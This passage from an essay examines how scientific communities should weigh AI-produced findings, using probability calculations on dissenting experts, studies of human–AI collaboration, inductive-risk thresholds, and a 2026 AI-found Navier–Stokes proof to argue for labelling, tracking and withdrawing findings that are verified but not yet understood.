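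| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | A drug regulator with an equally good record says no | Other authorities count as evidence |
| The user has evidence that the system probably did not consider | The pharmacologist has unpublished patient records | The verdict replaces only reasons that the authority took into account |

In practice, then, Lange's version of weighing, once he states it as a rule, is very close to preemption with exceptions. This supports Lackey's complaint that preemption with enough exceptions becomes weighing. Lange thinks his view has the advantage of keeping experts involved and preserving their skills, because they have to watch for the four grounds. But a preemptionist who accepts the exceptions in the table would have to watch for them too.

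Lange's rule and his definition lead to different conclusions about the pharmacologist if she has no new evidence. She is right 70% of the time, so she isn't comparable to a system that is right 95% of the time, and none of the other grounds applies. Under the rule, doctors should therefore defer to the system, but under the definition they should add her opinion to the system's, which should lower their confidence at least a little. This matters more when several experts disagree with the system, because the rule doesn't specify whether a group of weaker sources can count as a comparable authority. It should allow this, since a majority vote of 15 independent pharmacologists like her would also be right 95% of the time.

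Lange's list is still useful as a set of questions to ask before any calculation. The first two grounds affect whether the 95% applies to this finding. Lange thinks few current systems meet the conditions for deference.

### How many dissenters it takes

Suppose doctors considered "safe" and "unsafe" equally likely before they heard from anyone. The system's "yes" makes the odds 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1, that the combination is safe. A pharmacologist says "no" 30% of the time when the right answer is "yes" and 70% of the time when it is "no", so her dissent multiplies the odds by 3/7. If k pharmacologists reach the same conclusion independently of one another and of the system, the odds are

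$$19 \times \left(\frac{3}{7}\right)^k$$

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability that the combination is safe.

| Dissenting experts | Independent errors | Errors that correlate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.88 |

One dissenter barely changes the probability, but four reverse the verdict, even though each is much less reliable than the system. An expert who agrees with the system multiplies the odds by 7/3, which cancels one dissenter. If seven pharmacologists say "no" and three say "yes", the probability is 0.39, the same as for four dissenters alone. The community therefore has to ask every expert it consults for a verdict and count all the answers. Four objections from a panel of 20 would strengthen the case for safety if the other 16 agreed with the system.

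The right-hand column assumes that on 30% of questions, all the pharmacologists repeat the answer in the same textbook, which is right as often as they are, and that they judge independently on the rest. Under this assumption, four dissenters leave the probability at 0.83. Dissenters beyond the third raise it again, because ten independent experts who are each right 70% of the time would rarely all agree. If all ten do agree, they probably followed the textbook, so they count as one source. Other patterns of shared error would give different numbers, but the community would still need to know how the experts reached their conclusions as well as how many there are.

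These figures also answer Raz's argument. Imagine consulting four independent pharmacologists on each of 10,000 questions.

| Policy | Correct answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the system | 9,500 |
| Reverse it only when all four disagree | 9,543 |
| Reverse it when at least three disagree | 9,031 |

Weighing the experts' opinions correctly produces more correct answers than preemption, so Raz is wrong that only complete deference can bring people up to the authority's level. But the gain is only 43 answers, and giving the experts slightly too much weight loses 469. If a community can't estimate the experts' reliability and independence fairly well, following the system may be safer than weighing their opinions by intuition.

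The result depends heavily on the system's accuracy. If the system is right only 80% of the time on questions like this, two dissenters are enough to reverse the result, lowering the probability that the finding is correct to 0.42. An expert's average accuracy can also be a poor guide to how much her objection should count. Suppose a specialist in drug metabolism objects to only 2% of the system's correct answers but 40% of its wrong ones. Her objection multiplies the odds by 0.02/0.40, or 0.05, and lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.49, a larger drop than three ordinary dissenters would cause. A community that expects to use a system often should record which experts object to its findings and how often their objections turn out to be right.

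### Whether people do better with an AI system's answer in front of them

The calculation assumes that somebody combines the opinions by a fixed rule. More often, an expert reads the AI system's answer and makes up her own mind. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone. They fell short of that better performer on tasks that involved making a decision, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, than on decision tasks.

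When people were more accurate than the AI system, their combined results were better than either's alone, but when the system was more accurate, adding people made its results worse.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A person who is good at a task can probably tell when a suggestion is wrong. The people who read hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for overriding the system. Raz predicted this pattern. It counts against relying on a community's experts to correct a system that outperforms them, although the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and few involved specialists judging research.

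Radiologists make a similar mistake despite their training. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray, which is the double counting that defenders of preemption warn about. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that giving each case to either a radiologist or the AI system would usually be better than having a radiologist decide with the system's help.

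More recent studies are somewhat more encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a language model that compared its assessment with theirs and pointed out disagreements. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the model's assessment first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%. The differences between the model and the assisted clinicians could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that clinicians made the model's answers worse, but it also gives no sign that clinicians improved them.

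The clearest gains come from combining separate judgements by a fixed rule. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), by Nikolas Zöller and colleagues, combined more than 40,000 diagnoses that doctors had made on 2,133 written cases with the answers of five language models. Groups that mixed doctors and models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models tended to make different errors. When every model missed the correct diagnosis, a doctor had often given it.

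The same approach has worked for research findings. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) showed neuroscientists and language models two versions of a study's abstract, one with the real results and one with altered results, and asked which was real. The models averaged 81% and the neuroscientists 63%. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025), Felipe Yáñez and colleagues combined the answers with a statistical formula that weighted each one by its confidence. The combined answers were more accurate than the models' alone, even though the neuroscientists were much less accurate than the models. This worked because both groups were right more often when they were more confident, and because different questions were difficult for each.

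The experiments support weighing expert opinion, but not letting an expert who has just read the AI system's answer do the weighing. A community can instead collect verdicts and confidence levels separately and combine them using weights it has tested on past findings. The gain will probably shrink as systems improve, since four independent experts add less than half a percentage point to the accuracy of a system that is right 95% of the time. The community can also ask experts what the system overlooked instead of asking for a verdict, because new evidence may lower the probability that a finding is correct much more than another opinion would.

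### How sure is sure enough

Whether 0.89 is high enough depends on what happens if the finding is wrong. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never fully proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

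Suppose that accepting a true finding gains B, accepting a false one costs L, and not accepting it leaves things as they are. If the finding is true with probability p, accepting it is better on average than not accepting it when

$$pB > (1-p)L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

In the drug example, B might be strokes prevented among patients who could benefit from both drugs, and L might be deaths from bleeding. If L is nine times B, the threshold is 0.90. With the system's verdict alone, the probability that the combination is safe is 0.95, which is above the threshold. A single dissenter lowers it to 0.89 and changes the decision, even though the combination is still very likely to be safe.

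| Cost of a wrong acceptance, compared with the gain from a right one | Threshold | Expert opinion that would still allow acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | Up to three dissenters |
| 3 times as large | 0.75 | Up to two dissenters |
| 9 times as large | 0.90 | No dissenters |
| 99 times as large | 0.99 | At least two experts who agree with the system |

The last row of the table gives a practical argument against strict preemption, which lets the system's verdict replace every other reason. The table's experts are independent, so when two of them agree with the system, the probability rises from 0.95 to just over 0.99. Someone who follows strict preemption stays at 0.95 however many experts agree, which is too low to accept a finding on which many lives depend. In the third row, the same person would ignore the dissenting expert and accept the finding when they should have waited.

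Even when a finding passes the threshold, testing it first may be better than accepting it immediately. With L at nine times B and no dissenters, immediate acceptance is worth 0.95B − 0.05 × 9B, or 0.50B, on average. A trial that always gave the right answer would let doctors accept the combination only if it was safe, which is worth 0.95B before subtracting the trial's expense and the harm to patients who have to wait for the result. The trial is therefore the better choice if the expense and harm total less than 0.45B. With one dissenter, immediate acceptance would do more harm than good on average, and a trial would be worth running if that total were less than 0.89B.

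Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. He argued that they can report the probability and let others decide what to do, since a mistake would have different consequences for different people who use the result. Rudner had anticipated this objection and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.89 has accepted the claim that the probability is 0.89. His answer has some force here, because that number depends on estimates of the experts' reliability and independence, and somebody had to decide that those estimates were good enough.

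Jeffrey's point about different users is still a problem for any community that wants a single answer. If the finding is wrong, a chemist who uses it to choose her next experiment may waste a week, while a doctor who relies on it may cause a patient's death. A community can deal with this by publishing the probability and accepting the finding only for stated uses. The drug finding could be good enough for designing a trial long before it is good enough for prescribing. If the community accepts the finding without restriction, it has to set the threshold for the most dangerous use it can foresee, because people who build on the finding won't check it again.

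Views about which errors are worse also affect the evidence. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas discusses a study in which rats received dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and disagreed about how many showed cancer. A pathologist who worries most about public health may call a borderline slide cancerous, while one who worries most about needless regulation may call it benign. An AI system trained on such labels will tend to classify borderline slides the same way, and its users may never learn that the labels reflect a pathologist's view of which error is worse.

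A system's average accuracy can hide a choice between errors, as it did for the two disease classifiers. Suppose the drug system is right on 99% of the safe combinations but only 91% of the dangerous ones. Its average is still 95% if half of all combinations are safe, but its "yes" multiplies the odds that a combination is safe by 0.99/0.09, or 11, instead of 19. The probability that the combination is safe is then 0.92 before any dissent and 0.83 after one. A developer that earns money whenever doctors adopt a new combination has a reason to prefer this threshold, and it isn't the one harmed when a patient bleeds. The people who set the threshold should therefore include patients who could be harmed, or people accountable to them.

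## Accepting a result that no one yet understands

If a theorem has passed every proof checker and specialists have confirmed its statement, even a community with a confidence threshold of 0.99 can accept it. Yet perhaps nobody can explain why it is true. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Hoda Heidari and Aydin Mohseni of Carnegie Mellon University call such a result a verified finding, meaning that people have checked its correctness by methods the community accepts. It becomes an understood finding once members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. If a community knows that a result is correct, does it have any reason to wait until someone understands it before accepting it?

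A small theorem shows the difference between knowing that a result is true and understanding why. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. If the claim holds for n, adding the next odd number gives n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², so it also holds for n + 1. A proof checker will confirm this instantly. A student can also draw a square of dots and see that the next larger square needs one more row, one more column and a corner, which is 2n + 1 dots. She can use the same idea to work out that enlarging a cube takes three faces, three edges and a corner, or 3n² + 3n + 1 dots. A student who had only checked the algebra would also know the theorem, but she would not have this idea to use on other problems.

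### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to calculate how air moves around a wing or blood through an artery. For a fluid that can't be compressed, with its density set to 1, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, such as stirring. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its million-dollar problems in 2000. A solver can either prove that unforced fluids always stay smooth or find a smooth flow that breaks down, with or without a smooth outside force.

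On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations that breaks down when a force acts on the fluid. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti, speeding up as it shrinks. Its speed can become infinite while its energy stays finite. For example, if a ball of fluid halves its radius and doubles its speed, its volume falls to an eighth and its energy per unit volume quadruples, so its total energy halves.

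The hard part is keeping the force f smooth. Anyone can write down a velocity that becomes infinite and solve the equation for f, but f will usually become infinite too. OpenAI's AI agents had to find a flow in which the equation's other terms grow enormous but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

OpenAI began the effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of the Clay problems had been solved. It used an unreleased model and told some groups of agents to prove smoothness and others to look for a breakdown. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The group that found the proof ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof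 in Lean and verify it. These figures are OpenAI's own. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the computing cost at $6–10 million.

OpenAI announced the result on a press call, and some of the first reports, such as Stan's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (2026), appeared before reporters could examine any proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), published the same day, mentioned the Lean check but added "if the result holds up to further scrutiny". Anyone who believed the claim based on the press call alone was deferring to a company about its own product.

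OpenAI then released a 166-page manuscript and the Lean code, and two weeks later NPR found few mathematicians who thought the proof was wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the code compiled as expected and mathematicians seemed to agree that the result was correct. As with the false twin prime proof, somebody also has to compare the statement in the code with Clay's. Because of the mismatch the Cambridge team found between the manuscript and the code, a mathematician who works through the manuscript to learn from the proof may be studying an argument that Lean never checked.

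James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the manuscript, which an AI system drafted. Gómez-Serrano complained that it doesn't distinguish important steps from routine ones or explain where else the ideas might apply, but he thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting.

That is a large loss for this theorem. Engineers will keep using the same equations, since no real fluid moves infinitely fast, but mathematicians had hoped for a method. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University told NPR that deeper insight into the equations would probably provide a new toolkit for complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence. Knowing only that a singularity exists does not give mathematicians that toolkit.

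### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster had been working on related problems for almost a year with Alpöge, who did this research in a personal capacity, not for Anthropic. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and on 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Tao (2026) wrote that they had spent weeks reworking the AI-assisted arguments into an acceptable form but had to release them far earlier than planned. Their method repeatedly adds smaller and faster ripples to a flow, and each layer amplifies the next until the new ripples take over. Buckmaster was able to explain some of the key ideas to Tao over the phone.

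Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that he then asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He also says OpenAI offered to let him write a paper about its result on condition that Alpöge, as a competitor's employee, was not an author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

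OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that it had offered the pair a joint announcement recognising their priority. It thinks de-identified data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but can't rule this out. It also points out that the proofs differ significantly.

The dispute affects how much mathematicians will understand in future, though not whether the theorem is true, since a copied proof is as valid as an original one. Researchers often learn what a result means by discussing half-finished ideas with one another. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) asks whether mathematicians can still safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), worries that people will stop sharing promising directions if even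 a rumour can set off a massive AI effort. Racing to publish also harms the writing. Buckmaster told NPR that he too had rushed out his paper and wasn't satisfied with it.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). El Espectador's *La carta con la que reconocidos matemáticos advierten sobre los riesgos* reports their concern that companies often announce solutions in a hurry, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. The medallists feared that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy fertile ground for new ideas rather than produce them.

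More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agreed with the medallists about understanding but was dissatisfied with their statement. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he objects that universities have judged mathematicians for decades by counting their papers and citations. He finds it strange to reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He is right that companies aren't the only cause. A department that wants its members to explain a proof produced by AI will have to give them credit for doing so.

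On 21 September OpenAI announced an independent mathematics advisory group, whose members include Martin Hairer, one of the medallists who signed the statement. NPR reports that the group will help review and communicate new results, but that OpenAI ruled out letting it advise on how fast to proceed. The group might therefore improve how OpenAI explains its proofs, but it can't slow their production to a rate that mathematicians could absorb.

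### The stronger result of November

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid's own motion can produce a singularity, with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as stronger than OpenAI's result, in which the vortex needs a carefully chosen outside force.

This paper also relied heavily on AI, but Tao considers its general strategy clear. The proof starts with a computed approximation to a flow that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. A simple version of the same idea proves that 2 has a square root between 1.4 and 1.5, because 1.4² is 1.96 and 1.5² is 2.25. This proves that the exact root exists even though nobody has written out all its digits. The numerical part of the fluid proof is far harder, and readers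 need a record of the calculation to check it.

That record was still missing in late November. According to the project's online repository, as reported in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026), a numerical certificate the proof depends on had not been released. Nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the Lean file states the real problem. Tao also thinks the authors still have to produce a proper, professionally written proof.

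Mathematicians had good reason to believe OpenAI's September theorem but could learn little from it. They could follow the plan of the November proof but could not finish checking it. However sensible its strategy looks, the November result can't count as an understood finding until somebody verifies it. Until then, it is better to call it a promising claim.

A companion paper shows that people can still understand a result produced with heavy use of AI. On the same day, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu released a human-readable proof that the unforced Euler equations can break down, along with a Lean version. Tao ranked the day's results by how well people had understood them and put this one first, ahead of the Navier–Stokes paper and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

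### Why correctness might not be enough

The Fields medallist William Thurston made the classic case for understanding in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. Collas (2026) recounts in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, rather than how they prove theorems. He denied that they had a quota of theorems to meet, and thought their success depended on whether their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics.

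The philosopher Finnur Dellsén extended a similar view to all of science in *Scientific Progress* (2016). He argues that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world, whereas Alexander Bird holds that it progresses when it accumulates knowledge. Bird's account would count OpenAI's theorem as progress as soon as mathematicians knew it was true. Dellsén's account implies that most of the progress is still to come, because people can learn from others that a theorem is true but have to grasp the reasons themselves.

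Dellsén's wording gives less support for distrusting unexplained medical findings, because he counts both prediction and explanation as progress. If a trial lets doctors predict which patients a drug will help, they have made progress on his account even if nobody knows how the drug works.

A community may also think it understands more than it does. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, in *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), describe three such illusions. Researchers may mistake an AI system's ability to predict something for their own ability to explain it. They may believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI tools can test. Or they may believe that a tool is neutral, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices.

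The first illusion is a particular danger with a proof as long as OpenAI's. A mathematician could ask a language model for a two-page summary, find it clear, and think she understands the theorem. She can test herself by closing the summary and explaining why the argument would fail if the force were removed, or by using its main idea on a simpler equation. If she can't do either, she has learned how someone might describe the proof but doesn't yet understand it.

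### When to delegate a task to AI

Heidari and Mohseni turn the argument for understanding into rules. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so that their conclusions will still hold as AI improves. They argue that even then, one indispensable aim of science is for people to share an understanding of how the world works, pass it on to each new generation, and use it for human ends. Their test for delegating a research task has two parts.

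- *Human understanding.* The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so in future.
- *Human direction.* People who answer for their judgements must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. Funders, institutions and the communities affected set the goals, and researchers oversee the scientific process.

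Under the test, how much researchers may delegate to AI depends on the task. In a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, the understanding comes mainly from the synthesis, so an AI system may search for the studies and screen them. In ethnography, where a researcher learns about people by spending time with them, handing those relationships to an AI system would change the research. Researchers may delegate the most when the task is checking work that people already understand.

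Nobody can observe whether a scientist formed her own interpretation before consulting an AI system. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want to test whether she can defend the work without the system in examinations, talks and replies to reviewers. They disclose their own use of AI, including that the wording of the two-part test began with suggestions from Claude.

AI systems may still verify results faster than people can understand them, so the paper proposes four rules for findings in that gap.

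- *Labelling.* A paper that reports an AI-found result states whether any human can explain why it holds.
- *Dependence.* An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
- *Building understanding.* Explaining a verified finding counts as research, and funders and universities pay for it and give credit for it.
- *Priority.* This work begins with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect what people should pursue.

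The dependence rule should require authors to name the particular findings they rely on that nobody understands, so that readers can see whether those findings matter to them. A general warning would soon appear on nearly every paper. Suppose 2% of a field's results are verified but not understood, and every paper relies on five earlier results, each of which relied on five others. If none of these overlap, about 10% of papers rely directly on a result that nobody understands. Going back two steps raises the share to 45%, and three steps to 96%. For Lean proofs, software could trace these links automatically, much as it already lists the axioms that a theorem uses.

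### The case against waiting

The strongest argument for using a result immediately is that delay can kill people. If an AI system finds a cure years before anyone can explain it, patients may die waiting for the explanation. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one.

The dependence Hardwig described is also normal in science. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, writes in Proofs and Prompts that expertise is selective and that understanding is in some sense a luxury. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen sees formally verified AI proofs as another tool for mathematicians.

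Heidari and Mohseni reply that their rules govern what enters the scientific record as understood and don't restrict what society may use. Doctors can prescribe a treatment that has passed clinical trials while researchers study how it works. This is a good answer, but it means that a lack of understanding is no reason to withhold a proven treatment, so they concede most of the objection.

Money spent on explaining a working drug still can't be spent on finding another, as Heidari and Mohseni admit. They also allow an exception where speed matters so much that researchers should skip the work of understanding, for instance by leaving both the investigation and its interpretation to AI. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must agree through a democratic process, the researchers must disclose what they skipped, the results must get priority for later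 study, and people must still choose the goals. In a fast epidemic there may be no time for a democratic process, so governments would have to agree in advance on who can invoke the exception. Most diseases kill steadily without ever producing an emergency, so the exception won't cover most of the deaths that slower research might cause.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that ordinary dependence is different, because when one scientist relies on another, someone in the community still understands the result and can be questioned. This is true of Nguyen's example, the classification of finite simple groups. No single person grasps all of it, but specialists can together explain its parts. There may not yet be such a group for OpenAI's manuscript. Heidari and Mohseni accept Ortmann's view that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but deny that it is enough for understanding. They are probably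 right, but this only means that the community has more work to do after accepting the result.

They also argue that people who understand a result can anticipate failures and correct them. This matters much more for a drug than for a theorem. A drug that helped the patients in a trial may harm patients with another illness, and doctors who know how it works may foresee that harm. A theorem with a valid proof won't fail on a new case, so the reasons to understand it are mainly the value of the insight itself and the new methods it may provide.

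AI may also help people understand these results. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) warns against assuming that AI systems are inherently unable to write exposition or build theories. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain genuine understanding with AI's help, as long as they can eventually explain and criticise the result without it. If AI systems become good teachers, people may need only a short time to understand a new finding, and a temporary label would then make more sense than a delay.

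The opposing case is therefore right that a result people have properly verified shouldn't be held back. It doesn't justify presenting that result as understood, or leaving the explanation to whoever has spare time. Mathematicians disagree about whether authors should meet a stricter standard. Hindustan Times reports that Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release his Riemann proof without fully understanding it, while Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended him. Early release lets others start checking and explaining a result sooner, provided the author admits what he doesn't understand, as Alpöge did.

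### What the Leiden Declaration asks

Mathematicians had begun writing rules before any of these proofs appeared. After a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, a working group of 16 researchers spent eight months on a declaration and published it on 2 June 2026. Fanatical Futurist's *Mathematicians raise the alarm of AI threats to profession as tech encroaches* (2026) reports that the International Mathematical Union, which oversees the Fields Medal, endorsed the declaration.

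The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) asks authors to disclose, in a section of each paper, the AI systems, proof checkers and other software they used. Human authors alone remain responsible for whether the arguments are correct and the citations complete. They should search for the people whose ideas an AI system drew on, and say so in the paper if they can't attribute an idea properly.

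The declaration asks authors to provide formal proofs where feasible and appropriate, but warns that a formal statement may not match the intended claim. Professional organisations should set standards for AI-produced results, which might include formal verification, cross-checks between theory and computation, or outside review before submission. They should also insist on peer-reviewed publication, which a press release or blog post can support but not replace.

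The declaration suggests that organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce. This is its most useful proposal for a proof like OpenAI's. The September release came with a Lean proof, but the manuscript lacked a clear human account of which ideas mattered. A ten-page description by a mathematician who could defend it would have helped more than another proof checker.

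The declaration binds only those who adopt it, and it acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. It also doesn't require papers to state whether anyone understands a result, so Heidari and Mohseni's labels would supplement it.

### Labelling a theorem and a drug

OpenAI's forced Navier–Stokes theorem and a hypothetical drug show how the labels would work. Suppose an AI system proposes a new molecule for a fatal lung disease. At first the molecule is only a candidate, and neither label applies, even if the system explains fluently why it should work. Researchers then run a trial in which 120 of 500 patients on a placebo die within a year, compared with 80 of 500 on the drug. The death rate is 8 percentage points lower on the drug (16% versus 24%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 13 points. Nobody knows which protein the molecule acts on.

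| | OpenAI's theorem | The lung drug after its trial |
|---|---|---|
| What people have verified | The statement in the Lean code, which the label should quote along with the names of those who compared it with Clay's | Fewer deaths within a year, in patients like those in the trial |
| What people understand | The broad picture of a shrinking vortex, but little of why the proof works | That the drug helps, but not how |
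| What later papers should declare | That they use the theorem as stated, or that they borrow a method from the manuscript that few people can explain | Any assumption about how the drug works |
| What would change the label | Several mathematicians can explain the main ideas, answer objections and adapt the method | Experiments identify the mechanism, and specialists can use it to predict who will benefit |
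| Priority for explanation | Moderate, since an error would harm few people but the method could be valuable | High, since a failure could kill patients |

Mathematicians can accept the theorem as soon as they have confirmed its statement. Someone who needs only the fact that forced fluids can develop a singularity may cite the theorem without mastering the 166-page manuscript. Citing the manuscript for a technique requires more care.

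Doctors should accept the drug for patients like those in the trial. If 10,000 such patients fall ill each year, waiting a year for an explanation would lead to about 800 more deaths (between 300 and 1,300, given the trial's uncertainty). Waiting would gain little, because biologists can study the mechanism while doctors prescribe the drug. The label should still carry a warning not to assume that the drug is safe for children, for people with kidney disease or for use over ten years. Understanding the mechanism might help experts judge those cases, but until then only further trials can show whether the drug is safe.

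## Monitoring accepted findings and withdrawing acceptance

OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), one contained a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. Few people can have built on them in a day. If the error had been discovered three years later, somebody would have had to find everyone who had relied on the manuscripts.

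Even a community that accepts findings only at 99% confidence will accept some false ones, so it needs a way to withdraw acceptance. When acceptance is withdrawn, members stop building on the finding until someone has rechecked it. This doesn't require proof that the finding is false, only that its probability has fallen below the threshold for acceptance. For the two-drug combination, the threshold was 0.90 and the probability of safety was 0.95. Suppose a new study, with an 80% chance of confirming a true finding and a 5% chance of confirming a false one, fails to confirm that the combination is safe. The odds of safety fall from 19:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.80. The combination is still probably safe, but because 0.80 is below the threshold, doctors should stop prescribing it until they know more.

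### What a community needs before it can reverse a decision

Suppose other researchers had accepted the ecologists' false finding of a 16% decline in deer, and a road agency had put up fences because of it. If somebody discovers two years later that the labelling system misses 40% of deer at night, the warning has to reach every study that used the same version to label night photographs, including studies by researchers who have never heard of the deer paper. A note that "an AI system labelled the images" wouldn't be enough to find those studies, so each finding needs an entry in a searchable record that gives the system and version, the dates of use, the kind of input, and the person who answers for the result.

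The community also has to know who depends on the finding. Citations don't reliably show this, because a paper may cite a result in passing or rely on it completely. Authors also overlook retractions. Hsiao and Schneider, in *Continued Use of Retracted Papers* (2021), examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited a work after its retraction, and only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* proposes that authors separate the references they have read and understood from those they have only consulted. It would help more here if they also marked the findings their own conclusions require.

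If someone removes a faulty theorem from a shared Lean library such as Mathlib, every later proof that uses it stops compiling. But AI-written formalizations often don't follow Mathlib's conventions, and people still do almost all the work of adapting them (Boldt 2026, *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*). If a proof stays in its own repository, people who cite it in ordinary papers get no such warning.

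Finally, somebody must still be able to do the checking.

### Events that should reopen a finding

| Event | Who should act first | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a new version of the system | The finding's authors | Rerun a sample of the original cases and investigate any disagreement |
| Someone wants to use the finding outside the tested domain | The new user | Test it there, and treat it as unaccepted for that use until then |
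| Someone finds an error in a similar result | The developer and the authors of the faulty result | Identify the cause, then search for other findings that share it |
| New data conflict with the finding | Whoever holds the data, then the finding's authors | Publish the data and reply to them, while the journal marks the finding as under review |
| A checking program turns out to have a bug | The people who maintain the program | Fix it and recheck the stored proofs |
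| The community withdraws a finding that this one uses | The authors of the later finding | Show whether their conclusion survives without it |

A new version of an AI system needs its own track record, but its release doesn't make the old version's findings false. Authors can use the new version to recheck those findings with little effort. If the ecologists' new system finds 960 deer in the same photographs where the old one found 740, at least one of the counts is wrong. Agreement would be less conclusive, because both versions may share a fault.

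Anyone who puts a finding to a new use is responsible for that use, since the authors may never hear of it. A doctor who wants to give the lung drug to children can't expect the original trial team to have anticipated that. When an error is found in a similar result, the developer has to act, because it may be the only one that knows which other findings came from the same model. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI wrote of an earlier set of results that "we take responsibility for their correctness". That responsibility should include looking for related mistakes.

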